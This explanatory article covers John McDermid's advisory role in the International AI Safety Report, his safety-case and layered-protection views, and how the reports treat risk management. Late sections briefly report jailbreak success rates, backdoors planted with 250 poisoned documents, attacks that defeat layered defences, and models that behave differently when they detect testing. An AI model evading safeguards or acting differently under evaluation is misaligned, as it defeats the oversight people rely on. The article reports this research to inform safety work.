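# John McDermid's role on the International AI Safety Report

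## What is the report, and what was McDermid's part in it?

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and on methods for managing those risks. General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. John McDermid, who works on software safety at the University of York, is one of its senior advisers, experts whom the Chair appoints to give the writers direction, advice and support.

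The report began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Thirty nations agreed there to build a shared, evidence-based understanding of the risks of the most advanced AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page that accompanied the first full edition. In its summit statement, the government promised him support from "leading AI academics" and advice from an international panel. When it announced the panel's members in February 2024, it said the report's guiding principles were modelled partly on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

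The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, a short document dated 1 February 2024, sets out those principles and the procedures that go with them. One principle is that the reports stay neutral on policy and make no policy recommendations. A contributor who thinks governments should license AI models, for example, cannot get that into the report as advice. They can argue that a method deserves a description, that a draft overstates the evidence for it, or that the writers have missed a body of research.

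### McDermid before the report

McDermid has been a professor of software engineering at York since 1987 and has held the Lloyd's Register Foundation Chair of Safety since January 2024, according to the University of York's *John McDermid appointed to Department for Transport's Science Advisory Council* (2026). He also directs the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which the university and the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, launched in April 2024 to work on the safety of AI and autonomous systems. In an interview for the Centre's *Staff Spotlight* (2025), he said he first worked on safety-critical software (software whose failure can injure or kill) around 40 years earlier. He recalled two early jobs, applying static analysis, which examines code without running it, to a 5,000-line program and investigating the fatal failure of a computer-controlled medical device.

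This is a career in safety engineering, the discipline of designing systems so that faults and foreseeable use do not cause unacceptable harm. Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A failure that happens once in a million flights can rank above one that happens every day, if the first brings down the aircraft and the second dims a reading light. Safety engineers also want assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. A braking system may be safe but lack assurance because nobody has gathered the evidence to show that it is safe.

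McDermid has advised government for years in roles unrelated to Bengio's report. According to the news pages of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, he was appointed a non-executive director of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, in June 2019, and was selected for the Department for Transport's College of Experts in May 2024. In June 2026 he joined the same department's Science Advisory Council. He has also worked with the International Maritime Organisation on autonomous ships. Most of this work concerns vehicles, vessels and workplaces, and he came to chatbots later. The assurance frameworks he has developed are used in aerospace, cars and shipping.

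McDermid's link to the Bletchley process predates the summit by a week. On 25 October 2023 the UK government released *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper on capabilities and risks meant to inform the talks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time; the paper defines it as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". McDermid and Bengio were among the eight outside experts who reviewed the text. The UK government thanked the eight in the acknowledgements and added that they "only provided comments for consideration", so the paper should not be taken as their views.

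Half of that review panel also appeared in the report seven months later, with Bengio as Chair and McDermid, Paul Christiano and Arvind Narayanan as senior advisers. It is a reasonable guess that McDermid came to Bengio's notice through the review. In his forewords to the reports, Bengio thanks the advisers as a group and gives no reasons for choosing any of them.

### Who does what

Under the procedures of February 2024, Bengio, as Chair, has final authority over the scope of each report, the membership of the writing group and the content, "including wording in the final version". He is responsible for the whole report from beginning to end.

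The writing group drafts the report. Bengio appoints its members and, separately, the senior advisers, whose task, according to the UK government, is to "provide direction, advice, and support to the writing group". "Direction" could mean steering what a chapter covers, and "support" could range from recommending a paper to supplying a paragraph. The procedures set no minimum number of meetings for advisers, require no written comments from them, and give them no vote. They do require the advisers' names to be published, and they give both writers and advisers "shared credit as contributors to the Report", although one person has the final say on the wording.

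Governments take part through a separate body, the Expert Advisory Panel. Each participating country nominates a member, as do the United Nations, the European Union and (from the January 2025 edition) the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The panel comments on drafts and must meet at least twice while each report is being prepared. Bengio and the secretariat try to bring its members to consensus, and Bengio decides if they fail. Members who still disagree with the near-final version may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

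McDermid has never sat on that panel. The UK's nominee for the interim report was Angela McLean, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, and for the January 2025 report it was Chris Johnson, Chief Scientific Adviser at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Johnson was still the nominee in July 2025, when the government last updated its *International AI Safety Report* notice on panel members. Under the procedures, McDermid was chosen by Bengio and did not represent any government, although he is an adviser to British departments.

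The procedures also give panel members, but not senior advisers such as McDermid, the right to record a dissent in the report. The absence of a recorded objection from him is therefore no evidence that he agreed with everything in it.

The secretariat handles administration, which includes recruiting writers on the Chair's behalf, convening the panel, collating its comments and coordinating the edits that follow. It sits in the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and some of its staff work at Mila, the Quebec AI institute where Bengio is based. A government body therefore administers the report, though the UK government says no government influenced it. Bengio wrote in his forewords to the first two editions that the UK had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence". The formal protection for that independence is his final say over the text.

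These procedures applied expressly to the first two publications, and the government expected to revise them before any further report. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the process for the second full report. A team of more than 30 people writes the text. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then a consolidated draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers and the Chair consider the feedback and use it "where appropriate".

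The 2024 account describes senior advisers as directing and supporting the writers, whereas the 2026 account describes them as reviewing a nearly complete text alongside many others. The role may have shrunk as the writing team grew, or the later account may leave out informal help. The safest description consistent with both accounts is that McDermid was in a position to advise the writers and comment on drafts, and that they and Bengio decided whether to take his advice.

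### The five publications

The series so far consists of an interim report, two full reports, and two shorter "Key Updates" published between the full reports. McDermid's name is on all five.

| Publication | Date | Experts contributing | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | 75 | 26, including McDermid |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | 96 | 32, including McDermid |
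| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | more than 100 | 23, including McDermid |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | more than 100 | 23, including McDermid |
| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | more than 100 | 24, including McDermid |

The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out just before the AI summit in Seoul. *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report* (Buckley, 2024), a notice for the trade association techUK, gives the exact date. The interim report lists McDermid among its contributors as "John A. McDermid OBE FREng", meaning he is an Officer of the Order of the British Empire and a Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which Bengio presented at the Paris summit in February 2025, lists him as "John McDermid, University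 of York". It counts 96 contributors, while the government's web page for it gives the rounded figure of 100.

The first Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*) covers new capabilities and what they imply for risk. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *Second Key Update*) covers technical safeguards and risk management, the subject closest to McDermid's own. The figure of more than 100 experts for these updates comes from their announcements on PR Newswire (*First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025; *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025) and describes the whole undertaking. The updates name far fewer people because they leave out the panel's membership. The 2026 report narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped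 the earlier chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

The group of senior advisers changed over these 21 months. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined for the first full report, and nine others left before the first Key Update. McDermid is one of sixteen people named as senior advisers in all five lists. This shows that Bengio kept him on and that he was willing to stay, but not how much he did, because an adviser who rewrote a chapter's outline would be listed the same way as one who sent a few comments.

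### How far the text can be traced to him

Each publication carries a disclaimer. In the interim report, it states that the text does not represent the views of Bengio, "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups", or the governments that supported the work. The January 2025 report and the first Key Update use the same wording. From November 2025, the disclaimer states that the text does not *necessarily* represent those people's views. The added word leaves open that McDermid may agree with the report, without indicating where. Under either wording, readers cannot quote a sentence from the report as something McDermid believes.

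The lists of contributors also don't show who worked on which passages. They give names and institutions, but not which chapters the three "chapter leads" of 2026 led or which subjects the senior advisers covered.

The interim report's chapter on technical methods opens with a section headed "Risk management and safety engineering". McDermid is a safety engineer, so it is quite plausible that he had input on it. That is a reason to ask him, but it doesn't prove that he wrote any of it. The interim report had 16 people in its writing group and 25 other senior advisers, besides the national nominees, and Bengio thanks several British research organisations for comments. More than 30 companies and civil-society groups reviewed the January 2025 edition. The writers could also have found and cited the large published literature on safety engineering without McDermid's prompting.

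McDermid has said very little about his part in the report. On 13 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, he published an account of the event on his centre's website, *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem* (McDermid, 2025). In it he describes Bengio presenting the report, and mentions in passing that he had been "fortunate enough to have the opportunity to contribute to" it. This confirms that he took part and did not merely lend his name, but he does not say what he contributed, to which chapter, or whether the writers accepted it.

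Neither McDermid nor the report's team appears to have published a fuller account of his part. In December 2024 he gave his own opinions on the safety practices of AI developers in *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (McDermid, 2024). A year later, in the *Staff Spotlight* interview, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy asked him about his work advising governments, regulators and global organisations on AI. He talked about under-resourced officials, the need for conceptual clarity, and what shipping can learn from air traffic control, but did not mention the report.

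## What view of safety did McDermid bring?

McDermid's own views on safety are easier to find. Between May 2024 and December 2025 he published several pieces on general-purpose AI, mostly with colleagues at York. Most came out after the interim report and some after the first full report, so they are better evidence of how he reasons than of what he told the report's writers.

They share the idea, much older than chatbots, that an engineer can judge a system safe or unsafe only in a particular setting. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

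They call this kind of work "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety is their term for how frontier AI developers assess a model's capabilities, largely without regard to any one use.

### How a safety engineer reasons

A wildfire detector illustrates the downstream method. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which McDermid co-wrote, describes a satellite that carries a neural network trained to spot fires in the images it takes. When the network finds one, the satellite sends the location to a ground station, which can alert the emergency services. Describing what the system is, where it works and who relies on it is the first step of the method.

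The engineers then look for hazards, meaning states of the system that can lead to harm. Here they found that the emergency services might miss a real fire, or might send crews to a fire that doesn't exist and have nobody free for the next one. One systematic way to build such a list is a hazard and operability study, in which engineers ask what would happen if each thing the system provides failed to arrive, arrived when nobody intended it, or came in the wrong amount or form.

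Each hazard leads to safety requirements, with numbers where possible. The wildfire service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. Its false alarms must not exceed the existing alert service's average of 52 a month.

Engineers next decide where they need controls by tracing causes in both directions. They work down from a hazard to the faults that could combine to produce it, such as a sticking valve, and up from the known ways a component fails to the effect on the whole system. They want a design in which no single failure creates a hazard. The usual remedies are redundancy (a spare), diversity (a second component of a different design) and more rigorous development of the critical parts.

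The engineers then gather evidence that the system meets its requirements. The worse the possible harm, the more evidence they need and the more independent the people who check it must be. Finally, they have to argue that the remaining risk, which is never zero, is acceptable. A 95% requirement lets the wildfire detector miss one fire in twenty, and somebody has to justify that figure to the people who live near the forest.

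### The safety case and how York draws it

In a safety case, a developer or operator sets out step by step why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, and backs that reasoning with evidence. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957, according to Habli and colleagues. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets the goals, and the developer or operator, who knows the system better, has to show how the system meets them.

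A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and the argument that connects them. A folder of test results is not a safety case, because a reader can't tell which claim each test supports or whether the tests are enough.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents the three parts as a diagram. It originated at York in the early 1990s, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). The table lists its main elements, with made-up wildfire examples.

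| Element | Shape | What it holds | Wildfire illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The service identifies 95% of captured fires |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue over each hazard in turn |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Test results on images of known fires |
| Context | Rounded box | The scope of a claim | The region and the satellite in use |
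| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement left without support | The hazard list is complete |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | A reason for a choice | Why 95% is the right target |

The broadest claim, that the system is acceptably safe, goes at the top. Arrows lead down from it through narrower claims to pieces of evidence. The main benefit is that a reviewer can point to any box and dispute it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. One of its examples argues that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated every hazard, with the stated assumption that they have identified all the credible ones. If they missed one, the system can still hurt someone even if every other box is correct.

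In the December 2025 interview with the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, McDermid said that many industries around the world now use GSN, but he and his co-authors acknowledge that proof of benefit is harder to find. Habli and colleagues write that a safety case can decay into paperwork, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan found. They also report that critics see little robust evidence for safety cases as a way of regulating, and they concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible.

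### The article of December 2024

McDermid applied this thinking to AI developers on 18 December 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had just graded the safety practices of six leading companies. None got more than a C overall or more than a D+ for its safety framework, the document in which a company sets out how it will manage severe risks. McDermid was not surprised. He had attended a conference in Berkeley that November, where developers presented the frameworks they were writing to honour commitments made at the Seoul summit. He wrote that the models are very complex and that the frameworks stress "post development testing" over "design for safety".

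A developer who relies on testing trains the model first, then looks for bad behaviour and corrects what turns up, whereas one who designs for safety starts from the hazards and chooses a structure that prevents or contains them. The two approaches overlap in practice. A month later McDermid and colleagues credited OpenAI with a hierarchy of controls that resembles the ones safety engineers draw, so his complaint seems to be about emphasis.

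He then called his own verdict an oversimplification and divided the problem into two cases. The first is a frontier model that people use online as a general problem-solving tool. For this case, he wrote that the only realistic approach is to test for broad harms, such as offensive output, and guard against them. He praised the UK's AI Safety Institute for working on this and for seeking a better "science of evaluations". Experience of designing for safety might also help, but he called that a research issue that model developers and safety engineers would probably have to work on together. In the meantime, he advised users to take care, partly because the models can be highly confident when they are wrong.

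The second case is AI that is part of a physical system or controls one, where a malfunction could injure or kill people. McDermid wanted a stronger approach for these systems. If an airline or carmaker uses a frontier model, the model's assurance should align with the industry's existing processes.

McDermid accepted testing as the best available course for general tools such as chatbots, but not as sufficient for machines that can kill people. He therefore did not ask chatbot developers for the safety evidence that an aircraft manufacturer produces. However, the same model can fall into either category, depending on how it is used. A model that plans a voyage for a human captain is giving advice, but it becomes a control system when it is connected to the ship's autopilot.

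### Layers of protection, and a drone

For the physical case, McDermid relied on two old principles. The first, layers of protection, uses several safeguards so that no single failure leads to serious harm. The interim report calls this defence in depth. The second, a hierarchy of controls, ranks safeguards by strength. Designers start with the strongest, such as engineered controls whose behaviour they can verify, and add weaker ones, such as a person watching a screen, if the first are not good enough alone. Human monitoring ranks low because people get distracted and, as Habli and colleagues point out, staff may not feel free to disagree with the AI.

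McDermid argued that an operator can benefit from the model and still contain the risk, as long as the protective layers do not themselves rely on frontier AI. He and three York colleagues developed the proposal in a paper on AI guardrails, which the University of York's *New white paper* (2024) announced two days after his article was published.

His example was a drone directed by a large language model, which turns an operator's instructions into flight commands. A separate, conventional piece of software stores the boundaries of the no-fly zones, calculates where the drone is heading, and overrides any command that would take it across one. This software doesn't have to interpret the instructions or the model's reasons for a route, so it is simple enough for engineers to verify by ordinary means, which they can't do for the language model.

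The company behind the drone has since described four test scenarios (Harris, 2025, *Safe Experimentation with LLM-Controlled UAVs*). In one, the language model directed a search while the safety module kept the drone within every restriction. In another, the module predicted a conflict with an aircraft that was not cooperating, steered the drone east and then let it finish its mission. The module also kept the drone out of zones that closed at set times, and made many small corrections to hold it inside a narrow corridor. These results show that the arrangement can work, but Harris gives no failure rates and lists verification of the safety module and a route to certification as future work. McDermid had called such controls "conventionally certifiable", which is a claim about what a regulator could approve.

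The principle predates language models. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues at NASA, described an independent on-board safety net for unmanned aircraft, meant to help enforce rules such as a maximum height. It suits such limits because a computer can compare a position with a boundary. But many errors, such as searching the wrong field for a missing person, don't involve crossing a boundary. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning* (2025) proposes limits on the model's reasoning to address such errors, complementing the limits on the machine's movement.

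### Why the layers must fail separately

An example with invented numbers illustrates McDermid's condition. Suppose a drone has two safeguards, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the second safeguard fails in one of every 100 cases in which the first has failed, so both fail together once in 10,000 times, or 100 times in a million.

If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, each safeguard still fails 10,000 times in a million demands, so it looks as reliable as before when tested alone. But the shared cause makes both safeguards fail together 1,000 times.

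| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One in ten | About 1,080 |
| All | 10,000 |

When one failure in ten is shared, the two safeguards fail together about eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Even if engineers removed every other fault from both safeguards, the 1,000 joint failures would remain. If all the failures are shared, the second safeguard adds no protection.

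This problem is likely to arise when one language model checks another. McDermid and colleagues warn that two "different" models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations, and they raise the same concern about safeguards adapted from one underlying model. An instruction that causes an error in the first model may well cause one in the second. The software that enforces a no-fly zone can also fail, but it does not interpret sentences and so cannot fail by misinterpreting one.

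Keeping frontier AI out of the safeguards removes one shared cause of failure, but others may remain. If the drone's controller and its safety module take their position from the same faulty receiver, both will be wrong. Attackers add to the risk because they look for the weakness that defeats every layer at once, while the sums above assume that failures happen by chance. McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, observed that safety engineering and cyber security have long affected each other but are still not well integrated.

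Like McDermid, Bloomfield and Rushby argued for protection around the model. At the same Berkeley conference, they drew on the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight control in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complained that attention was shifting from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". They thought the opposite shift was necessary.

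### When the learned component matters

An outside check is not always enough. Only the neural network on the satellite looks for fires, so no other component can check whether it has missed one. In such cases the engineers have to assure the learned component itself, and York has two methods for this. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole system, including its behaviour outside the conditions its designers planned for. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) traces the requirements on the learned component through its data, training, testing and deployment.

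Habli and colleagues show the benefit of this approach using a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors had identified sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, as a hazard because they can seriously harm a patient. The first version of the model recommended a large change between consecutive doses in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers then retrained the model with information about the relative change in dose and a penalty for large changes, which reduced the figure to 8%.

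This is a small example of design for safety, since the researchers changed how they trained the model to address a known hazard. But the new version still recommended large dose changes nearly three times as often as the clinicians made them, and the comparison measures doses, not whether patients would have recovered. The method also depended on someone being able to identify and quantify the hazard.

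### Beyond engineering

McDermid thinks AI safety needs other disciplines as well as engineering. At the Paris summit events in February 2025, he heard the computer scientist Michael Jordan describe a new discipline for responsible AI that would combine computer science, statistics and economics. McDermid wrote that there was "arguably a need to add safety engineering, sociology and ethics", because AI incidents involve harder trade-offs than a game between two parties. In an earlier newsletter article in *AI Safety* (Habli and McDermid, 2024), he and Habli had discussed the widening range of harms that AI might cause.

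A hospital example shows why sociology belongs on his list. The written procedure for giving an intravenous drug requires nurses to have a prescription first. Habli and colleagues note that in an emergency, a doctor may tell the nurse to give the drug before the prescription is written. An AI system that enforced the written rule would delay treatment, and engineers who had only read the procedure would miss this hazard. Engineers also need ethics to decide which risks are acceptable, since one group may bear the risk while another gets the benefit.

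### Where the approach is weakest

When asked in December 2025 about the biggest changes in his field, McDermid named three from the previous ten years, each of which makes a different part of the method harder to apply. The first is autonomous systems, which encounter situations that nobody listed in advance. He told the Centre for Assuring Autonomy that people used to handle such situations, as when controllers rerouted Atlantic air traffic after the attacks of 11 September 2001 without a plan or precedent. The second is machine learning, which is opaque and so makes it hard to trace a failure to its cause. The third is groups of systems, such as swarms of drones, whose emergent behaviour engineers can observe and control only in part.

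General-purpose AI adds a more basic problem. The method begins with a system and its setting, but a model with no fixed use has no fixed setting. The list of possible hazards is therefore endless, and engineers cannot defend the assumption that theirs is complete. McDermid and colleagues describe encountering a mild form of this problem with an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or use them only at the back. Analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one real design, even though a motor has only a handful of uses, far fewer than a general-purpose model.

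As a partial answer, Habli and colleagues would have developers establish with high confidence that a model lacks capabilities that are worrying wherever it is used, such as hiding its behaviour during tests. They would leave the judgement of safety until someone has settled on a use. McDermid and colleagues also suggest an idea they call speculative, which is to catalogue the general ways in which models go wrong so that engineers can ask what each would mean in a given application. For example, a model may perform worse when conditions differ from those in training. Engineers working on a self-driving car would then ask whether moving from French to German roads, or from American to British ones, would put it on a dangerous path.

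Safety engineers do most of their analysis by hand, which McDermid and colleagues consider impossible at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. They suggest that the models might help search for their own failures. That could speed up the work, but it would also bring back the problem of shared causes, because a model may miss the same failures its developers need it to find.

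## How do the reports treat risk management, assurance and safety cases?

In its section on risk management and safety engineering, the interim report of May 2024 found that neither was well established for general-purpose AI, because the technology was changing fast, nobody understood it well, and people could apply it to almost anything. The report concluded that many technical methods reduce risk but that none could prove a system safe.

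Later editions did not overturn that judgement, but the material around it changed a great deal. The 2024 and January 2025 editions mostly described methods that AI developers could borrow from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries, while the February 2026 edition mostly described what developers were already doing.

### What the interim report borrowed

The writers started from the difficulty of measuring risk. A company can measure how often its spam filter blocks genuine emails, but it can't so easily measure the risk that a chatbot will produce toxic text, because people disagree about what is toxic and the answer depends on the prompt and the user's intention. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, can show that a harmful output is possible. The writers pointed out that it doesn't show the two quantities that make up risk: how often the model would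 produce that output in real use and how much harm would follow.

They therefore turned to safety engineering and described four approaches. One was safety analysis, which traces how a component failure could lead to a plane crash or a reactor meltdown. Their account of it is brief but conventional, while their accounts of safety by design and "safety of the intended function" are further from standard usage.

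They described safety by design as making users' safety central to how a company designs and develops a product, which is close to how Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which regulates online services, uses the phrase. Safety engineers use it more strictly, to mean designing hazards out or containing them. The writers' example was restricting access to a model, for instance by limiting how long a user can interact with it. Microsoft did something similar in February 2023, when it capped the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after long ones had produced erratic replies. The cap made bad behaviour less likely but didn't change the model, so a safety engineer would call it an operating restriction and rank it as a weaker control.

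The other phrase comes from the car industry. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, is titled "Safety of the intended functionality" and deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, low sun might blind the camera that an automatic braking system relies on. Every part works as its maker specified, yet the car does not brake. Engineers who follow the standard look for such shortcomings and for ways drivers might foreseeably misuse the system.

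The interim report expressed this as a requirement for evidence that a system is safe "when operating as intended". That isn't wrong, but a reader could take it to mean showing that the system works under favourable conditions. The wording leaves out the idea that a system can cause harm without any component failing, which applies especially well to language models. For example, when a chatbot confidently recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, usually no component has failed.

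### The nuclear limit

The fourth approach was quantitative risk assessment, in which engineers use a mathematical model of a plant to estimate the probability of an accident and compare it with a regulator's limit. A footnote gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires operators to keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million.

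The footnote doesn't give the time period the figure covers, and the figure means little without it. Nuclear regulators normally express such limits per reactor per year. On that basis, a fleet of 100 reactors running for 40 years would have about a 0.4% chance of a release if every reactor were exactly at the limit.

The writers most valued public accountability here, with a public body setting a limit on acceptable risk and outsiders able to see what it decided. But they thought quantitative methods for general-purpose AI were too immature to support such a limit, and they doubted that some harms, such as bias and misinformation, would ever suit one. They still saw a use for rough estimates, because making them forces people to state their assumptions.

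### Safety cases and layers in 2024

The interim report presents a safety case as putting the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a product's risk stays below the maximum a regulator allows. York's definition is broader and covers whether a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Regulators can require a safety case without setting a single numerical limit. British regulators commonly ask operators to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

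The writers thought safety cases would be easier to make for less capable models, but they named two limits. A regulator or third party needs enough expertise to judge the argument, and safety cases often leave out important risks. For the second point they cited the Nimrod Review, which examined the loss of an aircraft whose safety case had missed the fire hazard that destroyed the plane. They suggested having outside experts write a "risk case" arguing the opposite side.

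The report described defence in depth as the practical strategy, since no method offered "full or partial guarantees of safety". It also noted that some developers had begun to set capability thresholds, which commit a company to specific safeguards once a model can do specific dangerous things. The report said it was still an open question whether meeting those thresholds kept risk acceptable.

### January 2025: closer to engineers' usage

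Bengio and colleagues finished writing the first full report on 5 December 2024, thirteen days before McDermid published his article on AI developers' safety practices. Several of their revisions brought the text closer to safety engineers' language. They cited ISO 21448 and added that a system can operate correctly and still be dangerous in unforeseen circumstances, although they still left out foreseeable misuse. They added ALARP to the list of tools worth borrowing and noted that accidents can have more complex causes than the failure of a component. They kept the nuclear example but removed the one-in-a-million figure.

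In the new example of safety by design, developers reduce the harmful material in the training data and evaluate the model for a wide range of risks before release. Changing the training data is a design decision, but evaluating the finished model is testing, which McDermid contrasted with design.

The definition of a safety case also changed. A new table of risk management practices defined it as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". The accompanying discussion kept the older language about a regulator's maximum risk and added an AI example, in which a developer might argue that a system could not cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. This example fits the new definition poorly because it concerns what a system cannot do in all realistic settings, rather than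 its use in a particular context.

The January 2025 report also softened the May 2024 report's warning that safety cases "often" address only a subset of risks, saying instead that they "may" do so. It dropped the remark that less capable models are easier cases.

On thresholds, Bengio and colleagues now distinguished three kinds:

- A capability threshold depends on what a model can do.
- A risk threshold depends on an estimate of the risk itself.
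- A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training.

The International AI Safety Report called compute an unreliable proxy for risk, although it is easy to measure and known early. The report illustrated capability thresholds with a commitment from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to put several layers of defence against misuse in place once a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. It added that assessing capabilities is not a full risk assessment. Knowing that a model could help a would-be attacker does not reveal how many people would try or how many would succeed.

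The writers added an analogy between defence in depth and infectious disease control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but work well together. They also added the caveat that layers could help against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, but would not generally be enough for systemic risks. For example, if AI displaces workers while functioning as intended, there is no single failure for another layer to catch.

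### November 2025: developers adopt the vocabulary

By the Second Key Update, developers were using defence in depth, which the writers had previously only thought advisable. Bengio and colleagues described four layers: training, safeguards in the deployed product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm.

They also gave figures for how vulnerable individual layers are. Attackers allowed ten attempts could get past the safeguards of leading models about half the time with inputs crafted for that purpose. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave when it received particular prompts. They cited research in which attackers defeated several layers by designing an attack for each one.

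The update reports that at least 12 companies had frontier AI safety frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year. It also found that many of these frameworks did not connect a model's capabilities to the harm it might cause. Companies often did not state how much risk they accepted, so readers had to infer it from what the companies promised to do. The frameworks' measures were also largely voluntary. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft.

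Safety cases appeared under assurance. Several leading developers had begun to refer to them in their frameworks, for instance to justify the safeguards they would apply when a model reached a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues added that adoption was limited and that the method's suitability for general-purpose AI "remains contested".

The reports' evidence on practice was discouraging. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had analysed reports from 20 organisations and found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. A company that doesn't check this may have good safeguards, but it lacks assurance in the engineering sense.

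### February 2026: the latest full position

The second full report divides risk management into four parts: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the process. Its tables list 37 practices, up from 26 in January 2025. The earlier table had a column for the industries that used each method. Bengio and colleagues replaced that column with examples from general-purpose AI and dropped some of the methods borrowed from other industries.

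| Method | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety by design | Example: limit the length of interactions | Example: cleaner training data and evaluation before release | Absent from the tables |
| Safety of the intended function | Evidence of safety in intended operation | Adds danger from a system that works correctly | Absent from the tables |
| Safety analysis | Component failures | Component failures, with an example about training data | Adds human factors, surroundings and interactions between parts |
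| Quantitative risk assessment | Nuclear limit of one in a million | Nuclear practice, no figure | Adapted for advanced AI |
| Safety case | Discussed with two limits | Discussed, and listed as a way to reduce risk | Listed as a way to analyse and evaluate risk |

The loss of "safety of the intended function" is unfortunate, since it was probably the borrowed idea best suited to chatbots, though the fuller account of safety analysis includes some of the same material.

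Moving safety cases to analysis and evaluation was an improvement, because a safety case helps people judge whether a system is safe enough but does not by itself make the system safer. But the entry is only two sentences long. It omits the earlier material on the burden of proof, the regulator's expertise and the risks a case may miss, as well as November's remark that the method is contested. According to another part of the chapter, developers' frameworks commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

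The longest table in the chapter covers the 12 frameworks. OpenAI's had two levels, "High" and "Critical". At "Critical", the company would halt further development until its safeguards met a specified standard. The developers xAI and Magic based thresholds on capability test scores. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, graded the likelihood and severity of harm in context and adapted its safeguards to each use. Of the 12 frameworks, Cohere's seems closest to how a safety engineer thinks about risk.

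Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI developers' voluntary frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. Test scores measure how well a model performs a task, not how probable a harm is. Bengio and colleagues also found no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it releases a model. Under a voluntary framework, the company sets the limit, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed, whereas in nuclear power a regulator sets the limit and the operator has to meet it.

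However, outside pressure was growing. By December 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California had passed a law requiring transparency about safety frameworks. The International AI Safety Report said it was too early to tell what difference the new legal requirements would make. It found no standardised external audits of the frameworks and described the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain.

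The evidence behind the frameworks had also become harder to trust, because models increasingly recognised when they were being tested and could behave differently in real use. A safety case that rests on such tests has the same weakness. The International AI Safety Report warned that a red team's failure to find a problem does not mean the risk is low.

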